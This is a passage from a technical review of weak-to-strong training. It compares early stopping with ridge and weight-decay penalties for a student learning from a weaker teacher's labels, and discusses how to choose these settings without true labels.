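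Moniri and Hassani simulated this with 500 dimensions, 2,000 true labels, 2,000 weak labels, σ² = 1 and the teacher's penalty set to its optimum of 0.25. With ζ = 0, the student did not beat the teacher at any penalty. At higher values of ζ, it beat the teacher over a range of penalties. For ζ = 0.89, their formula implies that the best student penalty gives an error of about 0.17, compared with the teacher's 0.236. In other simulations, with ζ at 0.8 or above, students also beat some teachers whose penalties were too large, although an ordinary ridge student can never beat such a teacher.

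The theorem assumes the useful direction exists, so it doesn't show that pretraining a language model produces one. But it suggests that a penalty's shape matters as well as its strength. Penalties that keep a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained state are based on the same idea.

### When the student's error falls faster than the teacher's

So far, the student has had a lower error than the teacher at a given amount of data. A penalty can also change the scaling law, which describes how quickly error falls as data grows. Suppose the error is proportional to n^(−e), where n is the number of true labels used to train the teacher. If the student's exponent e is larger than the teacher's, its relative advantage keeps growing with n. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, work out when this happens.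 Both models have a layer of fixed random features, as in Medvedev and colleagues' work, but here both learn by ridge regression from a finite number of examples.

The k-th eigenvalue is k^(−α), with α above 1. The k-th coefficient of the truth is k^(−(1 + 2αr)/2), so a larger r means that the truth is more concentrated in the leading directions. A model learns the directions whose eigenvalues exceed a cutoff set by its penalty, its width and its number of examples. Call the number of these directions n^z. Given enough random features, the two parts of a teacher's squared error are proportional to

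- n^(−2αRz), where R is the smaller of r and 1. This is the bias, the part of the truth the model misses.
- n^(z − 1). This is the variance, the part that comes from fitting noise in the true labels.

Learning more directions reduces the bias and increases the variance. The best compromise is z = 1/(1 + 2αR), which gives an exponent of 2αR/(1 + 2αR). This is the highest exponent either model can achieve, so a student cannot improve on the scaling law of an optimally tuned teacher. When the teacher is not optimal, the student can have a better exponent only if it learns fewer directions than the teacher.

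In a hypothetical case with α = 2 and r = ½, the ideal number of directions is n^(1/3) and the best exponent is 2/3. A teacher with plenty of features and almost no penalty fits about n directions, and its variance does not shrink as n grows. A student with the same number of weak labels can reach the best exponent by setting its cutoff at n^(1/3) directions. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 true labels then barely changes the teacher's error but divides the student's by about 100. Ignoring constants, the student's cutoff moves from the 10th direction, with an eigenvalue of 1/100, to the 100th, with an eigenvalue of 1/10,000, so the penalty per weak label must also fall by a factor of 100.

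The cutoff doesn't have to be exact for the student to gain. If the teacher learns n^(1/2) directions, its exponent is ½, and a student with enough weak labels and features has a higher exponent if it learns between n^(1/4) and n^(1/2) directions. With a million true labels, that range is about 32 to 1,000 directions, and the best value is around 100.

If variance dominates the teacher's error, some combination of student size, data and penalty always gives a better exponent. If bias dominates, the student can improve the exponent only if it is wider than the teacher and r is above ½. These gains can occur even when the teacher's training labels contain no noise, because some of the teacher's error comes from having too few random features.

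Wu, Chen and colleagues derive these exponents from a formula that approximates the student's error. They prove the approximation accurate enough in only some of the cases, including some where the student reaches the best possible rate while the teacher does not improve at all. In simulations with 20,000-dimensional Gaussian data, the measured errors followed the predicted rates. The formula also predicted errors well on MNIST's handwritten digits.

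They contrast their result with earlier work on ridgeless linear regression by Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in which training on another model's labels could lower the error but not improve the scaling law. The comparison is not exact because Ildiz and colleagues, as Zeinalpour and Najafi point out, measured improvement against training on true labels, whereas weak-to-strong gains are measured against the teacher.

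A closer comparison is Zeinalpour and Najafi's ridgeless student, which can filter out the teacher's errors because weak labels are scarce. Extra labels eventually eliminate its gain unless the student's width constrains it more than the number of labels does. A ridge penalty can do this filtering instead, so the student can use more weak labels without having to copy more of the teacher's errors. But if the loss is summed over all examples, as Wu, Chen and colleagues do, the penalty has to grow with the number of weak labels, because a fixed penalty loses its effect as that number grows without limit.

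## How far early stopping and ridge regression are interchangeable

Early stopping and a ridge penalty both filter the teacher's signal by eigenvalue. To compare them, we match a training time t with a penalty λ = 1/t, so a short run corresponds to a strong penalty. For a direction with eigenvalue s, let u = ts. The early-stopped student copies a fraction 1 − exp(−u) of the teacher's signal in that direction, and the ridge student copies u/(1 + u).

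| u | Early stopping | Ridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.132 |
| 2.5 | 0.918 | 0.714 | 0.204 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

For small u both fractions are close to u, so the two students barely differ in slow directions. The stopped student always copies more. The difference peaks at about 0.20 near u = 2.5 and then closes slowly, because the ridge student's shortfall shrinks only like 1/u while the stopped student's shrinks exponentially. At u = 10 the ridge student is still missing 9% of the signal.

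No single penalty reproduces the early stopping filter in every direction at once. A separate penalty for each direction does, as Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) show in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Stopping at time t gives exactly the ridge solution with penalty

s / (exp(ts) − 1)

in the direction with eigenvalue s. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, extend this to gradient descent with steps of finite size and almost any schedule of step sizes. With t = 5, the equivalent penalty is 0.195 where s = 0.01 but only 0.007 where s = 1. Early stopping therefore resembles the weighted penalty of Moniri and Hassani, which spares a direction the student learned in pretraining. But it spares any direction in which the features vary strongly, useful or not.

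### The 1.69 bound

Ali and colleagues consider a model that learns from labels that are correct apart from random noise with variance σ². The risk is the expected squared error. In each direction it has two parts: the truth the model hasn't learned yet, and the noise it has copied. If β is the true weight in a direction and n the number of examples, the risk in that direction is

- β² exp(−2u) + (σ²/ns) (1 − exp(−u))² for early stopping
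- β² / (1 + u)² + (σ²/ns) (u/(1 + u))² for ridge

The first part is always smaller for early stopping, because exp(−u) is never larger than 1/(1 + u). The second part is larger, because the stopped model copies more noise, but the fraction it copies is never more than 1.2985 times the ridge model's. This maximum occurs near u = 1.8, and its square is 1.6862, so the stopped model's risk is at most 1.69 times that of the matched ridge model in each direction, and therefore in total. This holds at every stopping time, for any features and any true weights.

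The bound holds in one direction only, and ridge can be arbitrarily worse than early stopping. At u = 5, the unlearned part of the truth adds about 600 times as much to the ridge model's risk as to the stopped model's. When there is little noise to offset this, the matched ridge model's risk is hundreds of times higher.

The bound also assumes squared-error loss, training by gradient flow from zero, and noise that has the same variance for every example and is uncorrelated between examples. It covers errors in the weights and in predictions on the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove it only as an average over true weights that favor no direction. In that averaged setting, no stopping time has lower risk than ridge with the best penalty, though the best stopping time has at most 1.22 times ridge's risk. In simulations with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the risk of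 early stopping was at most 1.22 times that of matched ridge, and their risks differed by 0.4% when each had its best setting.

A teacher's errors are systematic, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to weak labels. The argument still works in each direction if the errors are uncorrelated with the truth, but it can fail completely if they are correlated. Suppose the truth is 0.5 units of some pattern and the teacher outputs 1 unit. At u = 1, the ridge student copies half of the teacher's signal and has no error, while the stopped student copies 63% and overshoots. Because the ridge student's error is zero, no constant multiple of it can bound the stopped student's error.

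### Which does better when both are well tuned

Matching λ to 1/t is convenient for proofs, but an engineer would tune each method separately. In an invented example, the truth is one unit of a pattern with eigenvalue 1, which the teacher gets exactly right. The teacher also outputs an irrelevant pattern with eigenvalue 0.01, which gives it a squared error of 0.2. The student's error is then

- exp(−2t) + 0.2 (1 − exp(−0.01t))² for early stopping
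- (λ/(1 + λ))² + 0.2 (0.01/(0.01 + λ))² for ridge

The best stopping time, about 4.7, leaves an error of 0.0005. The best ridge penalty, about 0.063, leaves an error of 0.0073, about 14 times as much. Early stopping is also less sensitive to its exact setting here. The error stays below 0.01 for any stopping time from about 2.3 to 25, an elevenfold range, but only for penalties from about 0.038 to 0.10.

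Ridge regression does worse than early stopping because it can't suppress the slow direction without also shrinking the fast one. At the best penalty, the ridge student copies 14% of the teacher's mistake and loses 6% of the truth, while the early-stopped student copies 5% of the mistake and loses 1% of the truth.

Early stopping's advantage is this large only because the teacher is exactly right in the fast direction. If we scale all the teacher's outputs down by a sixth, the teacher's error falls to 0.167, but neither student can recover the missing sixth of the true signal. Tuned stopping then leaves an error of 0.029 and tuned ridge 0.045, so ridge's error is 1.6 times as large as early stopping's instead of 14 times.

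The outcome also changes if the original teacher's error of 0.2 lies in another direction with eigenvalue 1. Both methods then shrink the truth and the mistake by the same factor, and both reach their best error, 0.167, when the student's outputs are five sixths of the teacher's. Even this small improvement would disappear in a yes-or-no task, because multiplying every output by five sixths doesn't change its sign, so the student would give the same answers as its teacher.

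Ridge does better than early stopping when the teacher's errors, relative to the truth, grow gradually from fast directions to slow ones. If the errors are uncorrelated with the truth, the ideal fraction to copy in any direction is a²/(a² + e²), where a² is the squared size of the truth and e² is the teacher's squared error. This fraction is exactly the ridge filter when e²/a² is proportional to 1/s. That condition holds, for example, if the truth has squared size 1 where s = 1 and 0.1 where s = 0.1, and the teacher's squared error is 0.1 in both directions.

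| Where the teacher's error of 0.2 lies | Best early stopping | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| In a slow direction without any truth | 0.0005 | 0.0073 |
| In another fast direction | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Equally in a fast and a slower direction, both with some truth | 0.150 | 0.141 |

Ridge's advantage in the last row is only about 6%, whereas early stopping can win by much more. The same asymmetry appears in a much more general result. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors of gradient descent and ridge on new inputs, allowing the true weights to favor some directions over others. For every linear problem it covers, some stopping time brings the error of gradient descent within a constant factor of ridge's. That factor depends on the distribution of the inputs and the ratio of signal to noise, and it can exceed 1.69. Ridge has no such guarantee,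 because on some problems its error shrinks more slowly than gradient descent's as the data grows, even with the best penalty at every sample size.

Ridge and early stopping differ when the truth is heavily concentrated in the leading directions. In the scaling laws for ridge above, the best exponent was 2αR/(1 + 2αR), where R is the smaller of r and 1, so concentration beyond r = 1 doesn't help ridge any further. The exponent for early stopping has r in place of R. If α = 2 and r = 2, the exponent is 4/5 for ridge and 8/9 for early stopping. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples then divides the ridge error by about 250 and the early stopping error by about 460.

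This theorem covers gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step. Language models train on small batches, often for a single epoch, which is closer to one-pass stochastic gradient descent. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues show that a single pass can do much better or much worse than full gradient descent. In one problem they construct, the error of full gradient descent falls no faster than n^(−0.2) at any stopping time, while a single pass achieves roughly 1/n. In other problems, the true signal is spread over many directions that gradient descent learns slowly, so one pass is too short to learn it and ridge does better. The guarantee that early stopping is never much worse than ridge therefore doesn't extend to a student trained on each weak label only once.

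### When random label errors make stopping unnecessary

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, map out when early stopping helps at all. In their model, the correct answer to a yes-or-no question follows a linear rule, but a fraction ε of the training labels are coin flips. The learner is a kernel method. Some of its fixed features are linear in the input and can learn the rule. The rest are nonlinear and mostly serve to fit individual examples. Let ρ be the strength of the linear features relative to the nonlinear ones. In the limit of many examples and dimensions, early stopping helps exactly when

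ρ > 1 / √(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The threshold is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are, so with noisier labels more kernels exceed it and need early stopping. At or below the threshold, accuracy on new inputs keeps improving until the learner has fitted every label, including the random ones. The nonlinear features fit the random labels with little effect on other predictions, so they act like a built-in ridge penalty. An explicit penalty adds to this effect and can remove the need to stop early.

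Above the threshold, the best ridge penalty always beats the best stopping time. This agrees with the averaged result of Ali and colleagues, since here too the true rule favors no direction. But the gains are small. For one kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová examined in detail, stopping at the best time improved accuracy over full training by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Ridge's further advantage was barely visible when training started from zero, but larger when it started from random values.

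They also trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, with randomly labeled pictures of cars making up 20% of the training set. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper ones performed best after memorizing all the cars, and early stopping brought no visible benefit.

Large students can still need early stopping because a weak teacher's systematic mistakes carry over to new questions. A network can memorize a random label for one image without changing its answers on other images.

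### Stopping a student that also has a penalty

Training with a ridge penalty converges to the ridge solution, so further training does no harm once the student has converged. Comparing ridge regression and early stopping at their best settings leaves out this practical advantage.

The two methods also combine. A student that trains for time t with penalty λ copies the fraction

s/(s + λ) · (1 − exp(−(s + λ)t))

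The first factor is the ridge filter, and the second measures how close the student is to converging. In the example with the teacher's error in a slow direction, the student's error is as follows:

| Penalty λ | t = 5 | t = 50 | t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.031 | 0.197 |
| 0.02 | 0.0011 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 0.063 | 0.0044 | 0.0071 | 0.0073 |

A weak ridge penalty protects most of the gain against stopping too late. Without a penalty, training 100 times too long removes almost all of the gain. A penalty of 0.02, about a third of the best value for ridge alone, preserves nearly 90% of it at t = 500 and reduces it very little at the right stopping time.

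Sonthalia and colleagues prove that early stopping never helps when combined with a ridge penalty at or above its best value. Below that value, it helps provided the step sizes don't shrink too quickly. Their proof averages over true weights that favor no direction and assumes random label noise. They confirmed the result on features from handwritten digits and color photographs, using artificial labels and six step-size schedules. With half the best penalty, early stopping still helped under most schedules, though less than with no penalty. With 1.5 times the best penalty, the error fell until the end of training. Early stopping also didn't help when the steps shrank very quickly, because training had in effect already stopped.

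The rule depends on the averaging. In the example above, the truth lies entirely in the fast direction, and even with the best ridge penalty, stopping at t = 6.5 lowers the error from 0.0073 to 0.0042. By then the student has learned the fast direction as fully as the penalty allows but has not finished copying the teacher's mistake.

### A limit on both methods

However well an engineer tunes them, neither method can turn a very poor teacher into a good student if the student starts from zero. Medvedev and colleagues prove a lower bound for both. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, if the teacher's error is L, then

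student's error ≥ ¼ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾ L²

A teacher with an error of 0.2 can't produce a student with an error below 0.034. For teachers with errors of 0.5 and 0.9, the limits are 0.19 and 0.65.

The bound requires that neither model could fit its own training labels better by scaling its outputs down towards zero. Early stopping and ridge both meet this condition. With either one, the student copies between 0% and 100% of the teacher's signal in every direction, so its outputs are already too small to match the teacher's, and shrinking them would make the match worse. Any convex penalty that is smallest at zero also meets the condition, and it doesn't matter which features the student has or how it acquired them.

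A simpler version of the argument shows where the limit comes from. If scaling down can't improve the teacher, the average square of its outputs is at most 1 − L. Its outputs are therefore too small overall, and a student that only shrinks them further can't correct this. The remaining distance gives a limit of at least ¼L², which a more careful argument raises to ¾L². The ¼L² limit still applies when the process is repeated, with each student learning from the last.

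The example with an error of 0.0005 doesn't violate the bound, because its teacher doesn't meet the condition. Scaling the teacher's outputs down by a sixth lowers its error. For the rescaled teacher, the bound is 0.024, and the tuned students' errors of 0.029 and 0.045 are both above it.

The limit does not apply to a student that starts from a useful pretrained predictor, or whose penalty measures the distance from that predictor instead of from zero. Such a student keeps its pretrained values in directions where it has barely trained. Suppose the truth is 0.8 units of a fast pattern with eigenvalue 1 and 0.6 units of a slow one with eigenvalue 0.01. The teacher has learned only the fast pattern, so its error is 0.36, and the limit for a student that starts from zero is 0.10. If the student's pretrained output already contains the slow pattern, by t = 5 it has learned the fast one and lost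 only 5% of the slow one, so its error is about 0.001. With a ridge penalty anchored to the pretrained predictor, the best error is about 0.008.

This is the more hopeful case for language models, since full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. Medvedev and colleagues point out that pretrained features alone are not enough, because a student that trains a new output layer from zero on top of them, such as a linear probe, is still subject to the limit.

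Early stopping and ridge can remain interchangeable when early stopping starts from the same nonzero point that ridge penalizes moving away from. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) studies a model that learns a long sequence of related tasks. One version takes a fixed number of gradient steps on each task, starting from the previous task's final weights. The other trains to convergence on each task with a penalty on moving away from those weights. With the best settings for each, the gap between their errors shrinks in proportion to one over the number of tasks. However, the features in this model vary equally in all directions, which excludes the cases where the two filters differ most.

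### What fails outside linear models with squared loss

Language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model assigns a low probability to the label. With this loss, the learning speed in a given direction depends on how confident the model already is, so it changes during training and the exponential formula no longer applies. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a looser link for any smooth convex loss, which covers linear models, including linear probes. The stopped model's training loss, plus a penalty of 1/(4t) times the squared distance it has moved from its starting point, is at most the lowest total that any weights achieve with a penalty four times as strong.

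That result constrains the penalized training loss, but we can infer little from it about which questions the model answers correctly. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues cite a more direct comparison for smooth convex losses, in which the ratio of the matched weights' sizes is between 0.585 and 3.415 and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. But two linear classifiers whose weights are 45 degrees apart can disagree on a quarter of all inputs when the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Weak-to-strong gains are often much smaller than 25 percentage points, so two students could fall within these bounds and still differ greatly in how much of the gain they keep.

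Adaptive optimizers such as Adam cause a different problem, because they take larger steps for weights with small gradients, which tends to reduce the differences in learning speed that early stopping relies on. Sonthalia and colleagues leave such methods to future work. In the extreme case where an optimizer learned all eigendirections at the same speed, the stopped student would always be a scaled-down copy of its teacher. In the example with the teacher's error in a slow direction, the best stopping time would then leave an error of 0.167 instead of 0.0005. The best ridge penalty would still leave 0.0073, because the endpoint of a ridge-penalized linear model doesn't depend on the path the optimizer takes. Adam adjusts individual weights, not eigendirections, so the real effect is probably weaker, but it would favor ridge.

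In deep networks the features change too, and the two methods can behave differently. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, trained a five-layer image network on photographs with 20% wrong labels. The test error fell, rose and fell again whether they weakened the penalty or trained for longer. The network performed best at two quite different penalty strengths, which didn't happen with early stopping. In a two-layer network trained on artificial data, only the penalty produced the second fall. Penalizing the second layer more than the first removed the intermediate rise and improved the best result. They also found that the double fall occurs where a linear approximation of the network is no longer accurate, so the linear theory can't explain it.

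Researchers can measure the penalty that a training procedure amounts to without deriving it. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a penalty whose slope cancels the remaining slope of the loss where training stops, so that the stopped weights would be a minimum of the penalized loss. The method recovered the expected quadratic penalty for early stopping in linear regression. The paper also uses it to estimate the effect in deep networks of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Applying the method to a fine-tuned student could show whether stopping it early resembles a ridge penalty.

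## Choosing the stopping point or penalty without true labels

The comparison so far has used the best setting for both early stopping and ridge. Finding those settings takes true labels, which an engineer training on weak labels doesn't have. Engineers usually hold back some labeled examples as a validation set, try several settings and keep the one that scores best. If the weak teacher also labeled the validation set, the score measures agreement with the teacher, whether the setting is a stopping point or a ridge penalty.

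### Why held-out weak labels favor imitation

In the invented example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the student agreed with its teacher on 80 when it was most accurate and on all 100 after copying the teacher completely. Validating on weak labels would favor the complete copy, although it answers 12 fewer questions correctly.

The example with one fast and one slow direction shows the same bias over a whole training run. The teacher gets the fast pattern (eigenvalue 1) right, and its squared error of 0.2 lies in the slow one (eigenvalue 0.01). With unlimited data, the average squared disagreement between student and teacher is

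- exp(−2t) + 0.2 exp(−0.02t) after training for time t
- (λ/(1 + λ))² + 0.2 (λ/(0.01 + λ))² with ridge penalty λ

The first expression keeps falling throughout training, so the validation score can't be used to choose a stopping point. The second falls to zero as the penalty does, so choosing the penalty with the best score sets it to zero.

| Setting | Disagreement with the teacher | Student's squared error |
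|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.331 | 0.135 |
| t = 5 | 0.181 | 0.0005 |
| t = 50 | 0.074 | 0.031 |
| t = 500 | 0.00001 | 0.197 |
| λ = 0.063 | 0.152 | 0.0073 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.165 |

A rule that uses only the weak labels and the student's outputs can't reliably find the right stopping point without an extra assumption. Suppose the pattern the student learns slowly is part of the truth rather than the teacher's error. The weak labels and the student's outputs are the same as before at every step, but now the student should train to convergence, and stopping at t = 5 leaves an error of 0.181. The rule gives the same stopping point in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. One assumption that would distinguish them is that whatever the student learns slowly is probably the teacher's error.

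Weak-label validation is still somewhat useful because real training sets are finite. A student that memorizes accidental details of its training examples gets worse at predicting the teacher's answers to new questions, which lowers its validation score. The score therefore detects memorization, though not imitation. A finite validation set can also help by accident. In the example, disagreement falls by about 0.12 between t = 1 and t = 2 but by less than 0.004 between t = 5 and t = 6. An engineer who stops when the improvement is too small for the validation set to measure would stop at about the right time, but only because the two eigenvalues are so far apart.

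If the label errors were random, held-out weak labels would be a much better guide. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that when a fraction η of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random,

error on noisy labels = (1 − 2η) × true error + η

When η is below one half, the model with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest true error. If a teacher with 60% accuracy made its mistakes at random, a student whose true accuracy fell from 72% to 60% would see its agreement with the noisy labels fall by 2.4 points. That drop is small, but it correctly reflects the student's decline. With the systematic errors in the invented example, agreement rises by 20 points instead.

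Toner and Storkey also prove that this guarantee always holds only for random, evenly spread errors. On one dataset with uneven errors, choosing the depth of a decision tree by noisy accuracy lowered true accuracy by 18 points. Neural networks did much better than the theory guarantees. Across ten noisy image datasets and six loss functions, stopping on noisy labels matched or beat stopping on clean ones, within measurement uncertainty, in 93% of cases. In most of those tests, however, the correct label was still the most likely one for every input. As soon as Toner and Storkey raised the error rate past the point where this held, the results of the two stopping methods diverged. A weak teacher always gives the same question the same label, so it violates this condition on every question it gets wrong.

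### What the bias costs in language models

Burns and colleagues trained their students on the language tasks for up to two epochs and used accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. Choosing the stopping point with true labels instead raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 points, and by about 15 when the gap between the weak and strong models was large.

Early stopping becomes more valuable and harder to get right as the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong student grows. When the gap is large, students tend to peak early, and the weak labels are a poor guide to when that happens.

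These experiments don't provide a matching figure for penalties. Getting one would require training students with several penalty strengths, then comparing the strength that scores best on true labels with the one that scores best on weak labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for stopping points, reporting accuracy at the best epoch, over the last few epochs, and at the epoch that scores highest on noisy validation labels. Until someone does the same for penalties in weak-to-strong training, we won't know whether biased validation does more harm to the choice of a penalty or of a stopping point.

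The closest evidence comes from experiments that chose the stopping time together with other training settings. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a fairly small pretrained language model, on eight English datasets whose weak labels came from sources such as hand-written rules. They chose the settings using true validation labels, using weak validation labels, or at random. With true validation labels, every method they tested became more accurate than the weak labels. With weak validation labels, the methods barely improved on the weak labels and did no better than with random settings.

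### The cost of the search

A single training run passes through every stopping point, so an engineer can save versions of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and score them afterwards. Each penalty strength needs its own run, so trying eight strengths takes eight times as much computation. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, say the main advantage of early stopping over penalties is that it needs less computation.

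Early stopping saves less computation if the step size is scheduled to shrink towards the end of a run, because a checkpoint from halfway through has missed the small final steps that a shorter run would have included. It saves almost none for a linear probe with squared loss, because once the eigendirections are known, the fraction s/(s + λ) gives the solution for any penalty with almost no extra computation.

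Full fine-tuning of a large student has no such shortcut, so early stopping takes considerably less compute than tuning a penalty. But searching over checkpoints is useful only if the score used to compare them is trustworthy. Comparing a hundred checkpoints on weak labels mostly identifies more precisely which one best imitates the weak supervisor.

### Stopping rules that need no validation set

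Raskutti and colleagues derive a stopping rule for kernel regression that needs no held-out data. Let η be the sum of the step sizes so far, σ² the variance of the label noise, n the number of examples and s_i the eigenvalues computed from the training inputs. Training stops just before

(σ²/n) × Σ min(1, η s_i) > 1/(4e²η)

The sum on the left is roughly the number of directions the model has learned, so the left side estimates how much noise it has copied. The right side reflects how much of the truth it may still be missing. They prove that, for several standard classes of functions, no method can improve on the resulting error by more than a constant factor.

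The proof assumes that the noise averages to zero for every input. A fixed teacher has no such noise, so σ² is zero, which makes the left side zero, and the rule never stops training. An engineer could use the teacher's error rate for σ² instead, but the proof would no longer apply.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, a method that monitors the student's own predictions. It counts how many training examples change predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when a moving average of this count reaches its first minimum. In their experiments, predictions stabilized while the network learned the main patterns, then became unstable again as it started to fit the mislabeled examples.

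Label Wave usually came within one percentage point of the accuracy at the best epoch. This held when 20% to 80% of the image labels were wrong, including when the errors depended on the image, which makes them closer to a weak teacher's mistakes than random flips are. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 40% of the labels randomly corrupted, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78.9% when 20% of the data was held out for validation. Part of that advantage comes from training on all the data. The only text experiment used news articles and a small network on top of pretrained word representations.

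Yuan and colleagues did not test a student trained by a weaker language model, and Label Wave may not work in that setting. Fine-tuning often lasts only one to three epochs, so the count would have to compare shorter intervals. They report that Label Wave may find no stopping point when there are few label errors or strong regularization, because the unstable phase is missing. A student may also adopt a teacher's consistent mistakes smoothly. In the two-direction example, the student's outputs change more and more slowly throughout training, so the speed of change has no minimum to detect.

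Disagreement between student and teacher is another possible signal. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. But choosing the checkpoint with the most disagreement would be a mistake, because an untrained student disagrees most. In the example, disagreement falls from 0.331 at t = 1 to 0.181 at t = 5, while the student's reduction in error relative to the teacher rises from 0.065 to almost 0.2.

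For reinforcement learning, where a model is trained on scores for its own answers, *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) selects checkpoints by their rewards on the examples the model is most uncertain about. On mathematics problems, this matched or outperformed validation-based selection. Rewards from a weak teacher would contain the same errors as its labels.

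### Settings borrowed from elsewhere

An engineer can also tune the stopping point or penalty on a task with true labels, or on smaller models, and reuse the setting. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and 8 of their 22 language datasets, keeping the full GPT-4 and most of the datasets for the final test. But a stopping time that suits a small capability gap between the weak and strong models is likely to be too late for a large one. Tuning on a pair of smaller models with about the same gap as the real pair would be better.

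A borrowed stopping point or penalty will rarely be exactly right, so it matters how much error each method tolerates. Early stopping tolerated more error in the two-direction example, but that example puts the truth and the mistake in widely separated directions, which is where early stopping does best.

A fixed training budget needs no search, but "one epoch" is not a fixed amount of training, because ten times as many weak labels at the same batch size means ten times as many steps. One epoch was already too long for the large-gap students in reward modeling. A budget can also be too short. In one of Toner and Storkey's image tests with uneven label errors, training for the full budget beat early stopping based on noisy labels with all six loss functions. It also beat early stopping based on clean labels, because their rule ended training after ten epochs without improvement and missed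 later gains.

### What a few true labels can do

Suppose that between two checkpoints the student's answers change on 5 questions in every 100, and that one becomes right and four become wrong, so accuracy drops by 3 points. About 220 randomly sampled questions would need true labels for the expected drop to be twice its standard error. If 4 answers in every 100 became right and 16 became wrong, a drop of 12 points, about 50 labels would be enough. Comparing many checkpoints takes more labels, since one of them may score well by luck.

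These numbers are small enough to be practical in many settings, and Zhu and colleagues found that the benefit of true validation labels usually leveled off at around 30 per class. But with about 10 true labels per class, simply training on those labels usually beat one of the best weak-label methods, which used them only for validation. The weak-label method did better with fewer than 5 per class.

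Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that those datasets were too easy. On two harder ones, training on true labels alone needed more than 1,000 of them to match methods that also used weak labels. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because these datasets have 77 and 31 classes, and 1,000 labels is only about 13 or 32 per class. Engineers can also use true labels both to choose the stopping point and to train, as one of the combined methods did by training on weak labels, stopping based on the true ones, and then training further on the true ones.

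The best way to divide a budget between weak and true labels depends on its size. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) used a half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to label data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and assumed that a true label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. They trained the student on weak labels first and then on true ones, and counted validation labels towards the cost. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, buying only true ones worked best with $1,024 or more, and a mixture worked best in between. At about $257, roughly nine labels in ten should be weak, with on the order of 100 true labels and 1,000 weak ones.

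Larger students needed fewer true labels. Ten labels were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92% accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, though Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have helped. If this trend holds, using true labels only to pick a stopping point becomes more wasteful as the student grows, because the labels become more valuable for training.

Sometimes only some of the labels are reliable. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trains a network to separate real astronomical events from false detections. Some examples labeled false are real events, but the researchers know that the artificial events they inserted belong in the real class, so they select the checkpoint that misses the fewest inserted events. This avoids rewarding a network for memorizing the unreliable labels,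 but it favors networks that call too many detections real.

Weak-to-strong research is motivated by tasks for which people may be unable to provide true labels, though they can still label easier, related tasks. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the labels from easier tasks to clean the training data instead of tuning the training. It trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is correct, then keeps only the weak labels that this network rates most reliable. The student trains on those labels with a fixed recipe.

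In one test, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model taught a 13-billion-parameter one to answer multiple-choice questions. The network that rated the labels was trained on a different set of questions. The student reached 74.7% accuracy with randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% with the selected ones and 81.2% with true labels. In five of eight such pairings, the results with selected labels were statistically indistinguishable from those with true labels, and in one they were better. The method was less reliable when the rating network was trained on a task with a different format from the student's, such as multiple-choice questions when the student had to solve chess puzzles.

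With a Qwen3 teacher, 98% of the selected multiple-choice labels were correct, which leaves an overtrained student few wrong labels to learn. For competition mathematics, only 69% were correct, so the choice of stopping point or penalty could still matter there.

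## Weight decay and penalties that hold the student near its pretrained state

Most fine-tuning runs already apply some weight decay, because it is on by default in AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. Weight decay resembles the ridge penalty in the theory, but it pulls the weights towards zero instead of their pretrained values, and it barely changes them over a short run.

### How little weight decay does in fine-tuning

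AdamW keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its squared gradient. With learning rate η and decay λ, it updates a weight θ by

θ ← θ − η m/√v − ηλθ

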